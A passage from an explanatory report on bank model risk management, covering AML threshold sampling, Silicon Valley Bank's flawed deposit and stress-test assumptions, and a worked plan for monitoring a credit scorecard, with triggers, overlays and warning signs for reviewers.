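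With only 4 cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 500. The bank can still act on the scores of those 4 cases. If all 4 scored above 65, it could lower the threshold to 65 and then sample again below the new one. If their scores are spread evenly, it would have to review 20,000 customers to find about 200 cases, and it might do better to look for what the 4 have in common and add a rule that detects it.

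Investigators should not know which cases come from below the threshold, because they might otherwise assume that the system was right to ignore those cases. Even with that precaution, sampling tests the system only against the investigators' judgement, so a laundering method that none of them recognises will go undetected both above and below the threshold.

Sampling is least useful at very low scores. Suppose 500,000 customers score below 50 and the bank samples 400 of them without finding a suspicious case. By the formula for loans without defaults, the 95% upper bound on the share of suspicious customers is 0.75%, which still allows for about 3,700 missed cases. The bank can supplement the sample by testing the system with invented transactions that imitate laundering, but this covers only methods the bank already knows.

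In April 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2021 statement. The Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, the OCC rescinded its own bulletin on the subject, and the FDIC rescinded its 2021 letter. SR 26-2 addresses missing outcomes only in general terms, by referring to data availability. The withdrawal removed the agencies' explanation of why a bank might deliberately accept more alerts, and their description of testing thresholds as prudent.

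Many monitoring systems are also sets of fixed rules, which the new definition of a model excludes. One such rule flags any customer who deposits more than $9,000 in cash three times in a week. The 2021 statement already excluded the simplest tools, such as reports of transfers above a certain value. Whether or not a system counts as a model, banks still have to comply with the anti-money-laundering regulations, which require a reasonably designed compliance programme with effective internal controls. A bank that stopped testing its thresholds because of the new definition would be taking a legal risk.

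### Deposit models and Silicon Valley Bank

Some models describe conditions that a bank has rarely or never experienced. To manage its exposure to interest rates, a bank has to assume how long customers will leave money in their accounts. To plan for an emergency, it has to assume how fast they would withdraw it. Ordinary years provide some evidence about the first assumption but almost none about the second.

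Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, got both wrong. The Federal Reserve treated them as separate problems in its review of the failure.

The interest-rate problem concerned economic value of equity, the estimated present value of a bank's assets minus that of its liabilities. The bank tested how far this would fall if interest rates rose. The result depends on duration, roughly the percentage by which an item's value falls when rates rise by one point. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of five years and $90 billion of deposits to which it assigns a duration of three. If rates rise by one point, the assets lose $5 billion and the deposits, which the bank owes, fall in value by $2.7 billion, so its equity falls by $2.3 billion. If the bank instead assigns the deposits a duration of four years, the loss shrinks to $1.4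 billion, although its assets and deposits are the same.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, it had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls the change "poorly supported", because the bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown quickly, its customers were unusual and rising rates tend to shorten the life of deposits. The change also didn't match the bank's own experience. It brought the bank back within its limits, but the bank breached them again as rates rose.

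A separate model forecast the bank's net interest income (the interest it earns minus the interest it pays), which the bank expected to rise with interest rates. In November 2022 supervisors issued a matter requiring attention because net interest income had fallen while the model predicted an increase.

Silicon Valley Bank could have compared those forecasts with actual results, because a bank sees its interest income every quarter. The Federal Reserve found that the bank did no back-testing of its interest-rate models and that its policy didn't require it. Examiners had noticed the lack of testing in 2020 and 2021 but made no formal finding.

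Silicon Valley Bank's emergency model, a stress test, was harder to test. It estimated how much cash the bank would need if customers withdrew their money in a crisis, and it assumed that a material share of the withdrawals would come between days 31 and 90. In early 2023 supervisors reached a preliminary view that the bank had not supported this assumption well enough. Moving those withdrawals into the first 30 days could have added as much as $27 billion to the cash the bank needed in that period.

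Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Past bank runs would not have prepared it for withdrawals this fast. The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2008 customers withdrew about $10 billion from Wachovia over eight days and $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days.

Silicon Valley Bank could have learned more from the makeup of its depositors than from historical data. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, and more than half came from companies backed by venture capital investors, many of whom knew one another. In November 2021 supervisors criticised the bank for basing its deposit assumptions on peers that weren't comparable and for not separating deposits by type of customer. A bank that separates them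 can at least ask what would happen if all its uninsured customers left together.

The bank can also work backwards, calculating how much customers could withdraw before it ran out of cash and then judging whether withdrawals that large are conceivable. For example, a bank with $100 billion of deposits that can raise $15 billion in a day fails if customers withdraw more than 15% of deposits that day. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that. But if 60% of the bank's deposits are uninsured and belong to companies in one industry, it has good reason to hold more cash or arrange more borrowing, whatever its model predicts.

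These methods only work if the bank accepts unwelcome results. In October 2022, when Silicon Valley Bank's stress tests showed large shortfalls, it changed other assumptions, which cut its modelled 30-day cash need by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* criticises the bank for changing assumptions to make its risks look smaller instead of fully addressing them. A validator can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence for any change that makes a breached limit look satisfied.

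Besides the models, the review blames weak management, reliance on uninsured deposits and the removal of hedges that would have protected the bank against rising interest rates. It also criticizes the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

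## Acting on incomplete evidence and recording the decision

A lender can keep putting off action on a weak scorecard, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did with the bank, because better evidence is always a few months away. To avoid this, the lender should decide before launch which results require action, who must act and what they will do.

### Thresholds before launch

Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve lets each bank set its own policy for responding to a deteriorating model. If that policy contains no thresholds, nobody at the bank has to act when early arrears rise.

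The lender's best early measure is the number of borrowers 30 days late by month three. It expects 80 per cohort, with a standard deviation of about 11.6. If it investigates at 100, a sound scorecard will trigger a false alarm in about one cohort in 20, which is acceptable because an investigation takes a few days of staff time. If it cuts lending at 115, a sound scorecard will trigger a false alarm in fewer than one cohort in 500. It can also cut lending when three consecutive cohorts total 300 or more, compared with the expected 240.

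Each threshold needs a named person, a deadline and a response. In a consultation draft, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2022) suggested responses such as using alternative models, reviewing results more closely and monitoring more often, followed by recalibration or redevelopment. It also wanted exceptions to be temporary and reported to senior management. The PRA later made its wording on escalation less prescriptive, but the draft is still a useful checklist.

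Some thresholds need no repayment data. Bailey (2025), in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, a PRA letter to banks' finance chiefs, recommends "operating boundaries", the range of economic conditions in which a bank expects a model to work. Suppose unemployment stayed between 3.5% and 4.5% while the loans used to develop the scorecard were outstanding. The lender could then review the scorecard as soon as forecasters expect 5%, without waiting for missed instalments. If it tracked only unemployment, though, it would miss a rise in rents.

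The lender also needs a way to report results that do not exist yet. In the first year, its monthly report should list the 12-month default rate as "not known until 15 February 2027" rather than mark it green.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | The result is within its threshold, or better data will arrive within weeks | The lender keeps lending on the same terms |
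| Investigate | A result crosses a threshold | Can become an excuse to postpone a decision |
| Limit loan numbers or sizes | Early arrears are up in a group that barely makes money | Turns away or disappoints good customers |
| Manual review | A person can check the suspected problem, such as forged payslips | Slow and expensive, and little help against concept drift |
| Overlay | Prices or loss forecasts need correcting before the scorecard can be rebuilt | Can hide the fault |
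| Recalibration | Complete cohorts show that the ranking is right and the rates are wrong | Does not repair the ranking |
| Withdrawal | The code is faulty or the ranking has failed | The lender needs another way to decide, or must stop lending |

Manual review is the response banks can most easily overrate. If loan officers spent half an hour on each of the lender's 1,000 monthly band 1 loans, the work would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff. The officers might catch invented incomes, but they would be no better than the scorecard at predicting which honest applicants will struggle when their rent goes up.

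### How an overlay can hide a fault

A lender that sees arrears rising in May 2026 cannot wait until February 2027 to correct its loss forecast. An overlay lets it adjust the forecast within days, and the PRA accepts that such adjustments are an important tool. In its *Overview of the principles*, the PRA also expects firms to have procedures for reviewing them independently.

A lender that checks only total defaults can miss large errors in individual bands. Suppose it applies an overlay that raises every band's predicted default rate by 30%, so that it expects 260 defaults among the January borrowers instead of 200, and in February 2027 it finds 255. If all 55 extra defaults came from band 5, the lender expected 9 there and got 62, while in band 1 it expected 130 and got 100.

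Bailey therefore wants banks to monitor results by borrower group, both before and after adjustments. The OCC gave similar advice in the handbook it withdrew in April 2026, telling banks to back-test their overlays, show results with and without them, and keep working on the underlying model. It also told banks to consider fair-lending law. If the lender raised prices only for customers from the price-comparison website, for example, the increase might fall mainly on one ethnic group.

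An adjustment described as "conservative" can still be unsafe. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC warned that an extreme value from a badly estimated distribution may not be conservative, and that a cautious assumption may not stay cautious. For example, assuming that mortgage customers will repay early is cautious when interest rates are falling, because the bank would have to relend the money at lower rates. When rates are rising, the same assumption raises the bank's forecast income.

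The agencies also feared that users would discount the estimates of a model they knew was too pessimistic. A loan officer who knows that the bank has raised every estimated default rate by a third may approve more borderline applicants, which offsets the adjustment. The agencies wanted banks to define and measure how conservative an adjustment was, and to tell users.

Every overlay should have an owner, a written reason and an expiry date. The lender could set the date at 28 February 2027, two weeks after the first back-test. If nobody has renewed or replaced the overlay by then, the lender should stop making band 1 loans rather than let the forecast fall back to 4%, which might be too low. Stopping the loans also gives the lending business a reason to want the scorecard repaired.

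### The monitoring plan, January 2026 to December 2027

The lender approves this plan in December 2025. The plan's dates allow for the lender's reporting lag. The lender's model risk committee includes the chief risk officer, the head of validation and the scorecard's owner, and reports to the board's risk committee.

| Date | Check | Who sees it | Trigger and response | Unknowns to report to senior management |
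|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily from 1 January 2026 | Blank, impossible and repeated inputs | Scorecard's owner | Share of blanks moves by 1 percentage point: fix within two days | Whether any borrower will repay |
| 9 January 2026, then after each code change | Recalculation of 500 scores | Owner, head of validation | Any mismatch: correct it. More than five applicants in the wrong band: stop automatic approvals | Whether correctly calculated scores still predict default |
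| 15 February 2026, then monthly | Average predicted default rate, PSI, overrides, economic boundaries | Owner, head of validation | Predicted rate above 4.4%, overrides above 4% or a boundary crossed: find the cause within ten working days | Whether the predicted rates are right |
| 15 April 2026, then monthly | Missed first instalments | Head of validation, fraud team | 40 or more: check for fraud | Whether late borrowers will catch up |
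| 15 May 2026, then monthly | Borrowers 30 days late by month three | Committee | 100: investigate, and decide on temporary limits by the end of the month. 115, or 300 over three cohorts: halve band 1 loan sizes and add an overlay | The 12-month default rate |
| 15 August 2026, then monthly | Borrowers 60 days late by month six | Committee | 125: review the size of the overlay | Whether borrowers are defaulting more, or only sooner |
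| 15 October 2026, then quarterly | Defaults projected from unfinished loans | Committee, board's risk committee | Above 4.4% on every assumption: prepare a recalibration | Defaults in months nine to 12 |
| 15 February 2027, then monthly | Back-test of each cohort, starting with January 2026 | Committee, board's risk committee | More than 223 defaults: compare with other lenders. More than 342, or AUC below 0.71: recalibrate or rebuild | Whether band 5 is right, and how newer borrowers will behave |
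| 15 April 2027 | Back-test of three cohorts by band | Committee | More than 30 defaults in band 5: start a rebuild | How the scorecard would do in a different economy |
| 30 April 2027 | Full review | Board's risk committee | Keep, recalibrate or rebuild | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| 1 October 2027 | Launch of the new scorecard, if the review led to a rebuild | Committee | Validation unfinished: delay the launch and keep existing limits | Everything about repayment under the new version |
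| 15 December 2027 | Results for 11 complete cohorts, and the next two-year plan | Board's risk committee | Any check missed since launch: explain it to the board | The December 2026 cohort and all later loans |

A missed check should count as a breach. If nobody has run the January back-test by 31 March 2027, the lender should halve its band 1 loans, as if the arrears had crossed the higher threshold. SR 11-7 similarly allowed staff to excuse a model from normal validation only temporarily, with a timeline for finishing the work and limits on the model's use.

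### The decision in May 2026

On 15 May the committee learns that 104 of the January borrowers were 30 days late by month three. That is above 100 but below 115, so the committee has to investigate and decide on temporary limits by the end of the month. The validators find no fault in the data or the code. Only 33 borrowers missed their first instalment, too few to suggest widespread fraud. Arrears have risen by about the same proportion in every band, the lender has not changed how it collects debts, and the PSI is close to zero. The remaining explanations are chance and concept drift, which the lender cannot yet tell apart.

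The simple projection from 104 late borrowers is a default rate of 5.2%. An unusually high count is probably partly bad luck, however, so the committee should not take it at face value. In past cohorts, real differences in risk moved the count by about 7.5 borrowers (one standard deviation), and luck moved it by about 8.9. The share of the gap that probably reflects real risk is:

7.5² ÷ (7.5² + 8.9²) = 42%

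The best estimate is about 90 late borrowers, 10 more than expected, which corresponds to a default rate of 4.5%. If the February and March cohorts turn out equally bad and share the same cause, the estimated rate will rise to about 4.8% in July. A shock bigger than any in the lender's records would justify an estimate nearer 5.2% immediately.

The committee then looks at where extra defaults would hurt profits. At the earlier figures of $700 earned on a good loan and $6,000 lost on a default, band 1 barely makes money even if the scorecard's predictions are right.

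| Overall default rate | Band 1 default rate | Profit per band 1 loan | Monthly effect of halving band 1 loan sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (scorecard is right) | 10% | $30 | Costs $15,000 |
| 4.5% (best estimate) | 11.25% | −$54 | Saves $27,000 |
| 5.2% (simple projection) | 13% | −$171 | Saves $86,000 |

The other bands stay profitable even at 5.2%, so the committee leaves them unchanged and cuts the average band 1 loan from $10,000 to $5,000. It could save more by stopping band 1 loans, but it would then learn nothing more about how those borrowers repay. The calculation assumes that income and costs shrink in proportion to the loan, though the cost of processing an application does not. Smaller loans are also easier to repay, so the lender will have to account for loan size when it compares later cohorts with January's.

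For the accounts, the committee adds an overlay that raises the forecast default rate to 4.5%, which adds about $150,000 to forecast losses per monthly cohort. It does not recalibrate the scorecard on one cohort's early arrears or go back to the previous scorecard, which ranked borrowers less well in development tests. It lets the price-comparison website go ahead in June but has staff track customers from the site separately.

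The record of the decision might read:

> As of 29 May 2026, we have granted nearly 25,000 loans with this scorecard, and no cohort has complete 12-month outcomes yet. By month three, 104 January borrowers had been 30 days late, against 80 expected. Our best estimate of 12-month defaults is 4.5%, and anything from 4.0% to 6.4% is plausible. We do not know whether the rise is chance, whether it will last, or whether band 5 is sound. From 1 June we will halve band 1 loan sizes and forecast losses at 4.5%. We decided against stopping band 1 loans because we would lose the evidence they provide. The head of validation preferred a forecast of 5.2%. The chief risk officer will review both measures on 15 July, when we will have three cohorts, and they expire on 28 February 2027.

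In February 2027, a reviewer will know that 255 borrowers (5.1%) defaulted and may think the committee was too timid. This record lets the reviewer judge the decision by what the committee knew in May. The head of validation's dissent is also worth keeping because it shows that somebody challenged the estimate and that the committee had a choice.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A validator can rerun the tests. Under SR 11-7, internal auditors were to check, without repeating the work, that others had done it on time and that limits on a model's use were effective. An external auditor mainly wants to know whether the loss allowance is reasonable. An examiner has time to review only a sample.

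Validators at any bank can borrow questions from the FDIC's October 2025 procedures for examining model risk management, even though the agencies replaced the underlying guidance six months later and the FDIC says the procedures may not suit community banks. Examiners who follow the procedures consider whether the bank's policy includes thresholds and the actions to take when performance deteriorates. If the bank could not run a test, they review its written explanation. They look for anyone who has softened a finding so that a model could pass, and for models that failed validation but remain in use. They also consider whether the bank's culture puts pressure on validators to pass models.

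For the scorecard, a reviewer should get the plan with proof of when the lender approved it, the committee's records, and a file of individual loans with their original predictions and payments. The reviewer can then recalculate the 104 from that file instead of accepting it.

### Signs of failure

A stable PSI does not prove that a model is accurate, because concept drift does not change PSI. If a bank offers it as proof, the reviewer should ask for early arrears by score band.

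A threshold that someone set after seeing the result cannot test that result. If the lender moved its trigger from 100 to 110 on 18 May 2026, three days after the count of 104 came in, the file's history will show the change. There may be an honest reason, such as a mistake in the original calculation. The reviewer can apply both thresholds and ask who approved the change.

A bank that keeps replacing its scorecard before outcomes arrive may end up without a back-test. Replacement doesn't justify skipping the test, because the bank can still test a retired scorecard on the loans approved with it. If each of the last three versions underestimated defaults, the fault is probably in how the developers build them.

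Changing the definition of default can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose the lender moves its definition from 90 days past due to 120 in November 2026. In the OCC's example of roll rates, 72% of balances that reach 90 days go on to reach 120. At that rate, the 255 January defaults would become about 184, fewer than the 200 predicted, even though borrowers' payments had not changed. The reviewer should ask for results under both definitions.

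An old overlay is a warning sign. A reviewer should list every overlay with its start date, size and number of renewals, and compare results with and without each one. If the lender has renewed the 2026 overlay three times and raised it each time, the overlay has become part of the model without anyone validating it.

Too few alarms should also worry a reviewer. If a lender runs 12 checks every month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about 14 false alarms in two years. If it reports none, its thresholds are too loose or somebody is leaving results out.

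### What supervisors have found

Each year the PRA reviews reports from the auditors of major UK banks and building societies. Bailey's September 2025 letter reports that not all firms had defined how they would monitor new models, and some had no operating boundaries and no plans to introduce them. Auditors expected firms to need several years to align fully with SS1/23, which had taken effect 16 months before the letter.

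In the letter, the PRA also says it expects to see gaps in the monitoring of newer models trained on recent data, because losses take time to emerge, but it still wants firms to address those gaps. The better practice it found included tracking more groups of borrowers to spot problems sooner.

Banks have been slow to fix some of these problems. The PRA's letters in 2023, 2024 (according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, 2024) and 2025 all told them that model risk remained elevated and that they should challenge whether their overlays were complete. The 2025 letter also encouraged firms to improve their models and so rely less on large overlays. The letters cover models that estimate losses for the accounts, not scorecards that approve loans, and they refer to "some firms" without giving numbers.

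Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice in October in *AI in financial services* (2026). *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expect it to respond with supervision and enforcement. The findings cover AI of all kinds, so they give little indication of how many lenders check their scorecards.

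Enforcement cases over lending models are rare, and they tend to concern fairness. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair outcomes. A regulator can bring such a case without default data, because a lender can compare approval rates between groups as soon as it makes decisions.

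The best-known case of a bank changing a model to escape a limit is older and comes from trading. In January 2012, one of JPMorgan's offices breached its VaR limit. The bank then adopted a new VaR model that cut the office's figure by about half, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report. The new model contained errors, and the bank later went back to the old one. The office lost more than $6 billion, and the OCC fined the bank $300 million, partly for failings in model risk management. Changing a scorecard's definition of default just before a back-test is similar, on a smaller scale.

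US evidence is limited because examiners' findings are confidential. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which had done no back-testing of its interest-rate models, is public only because the bank failed. US regulators may also be focusing on other issues. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have been asking banks about Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence and control over autonomous systems.

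The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the FCA, covers AI and machine learning, so it may miss ordinary points-based scorecards. For the US, there appears to be no public count of how many banks tracked early arrears under SR 11-7, or of how many have stopped since April.
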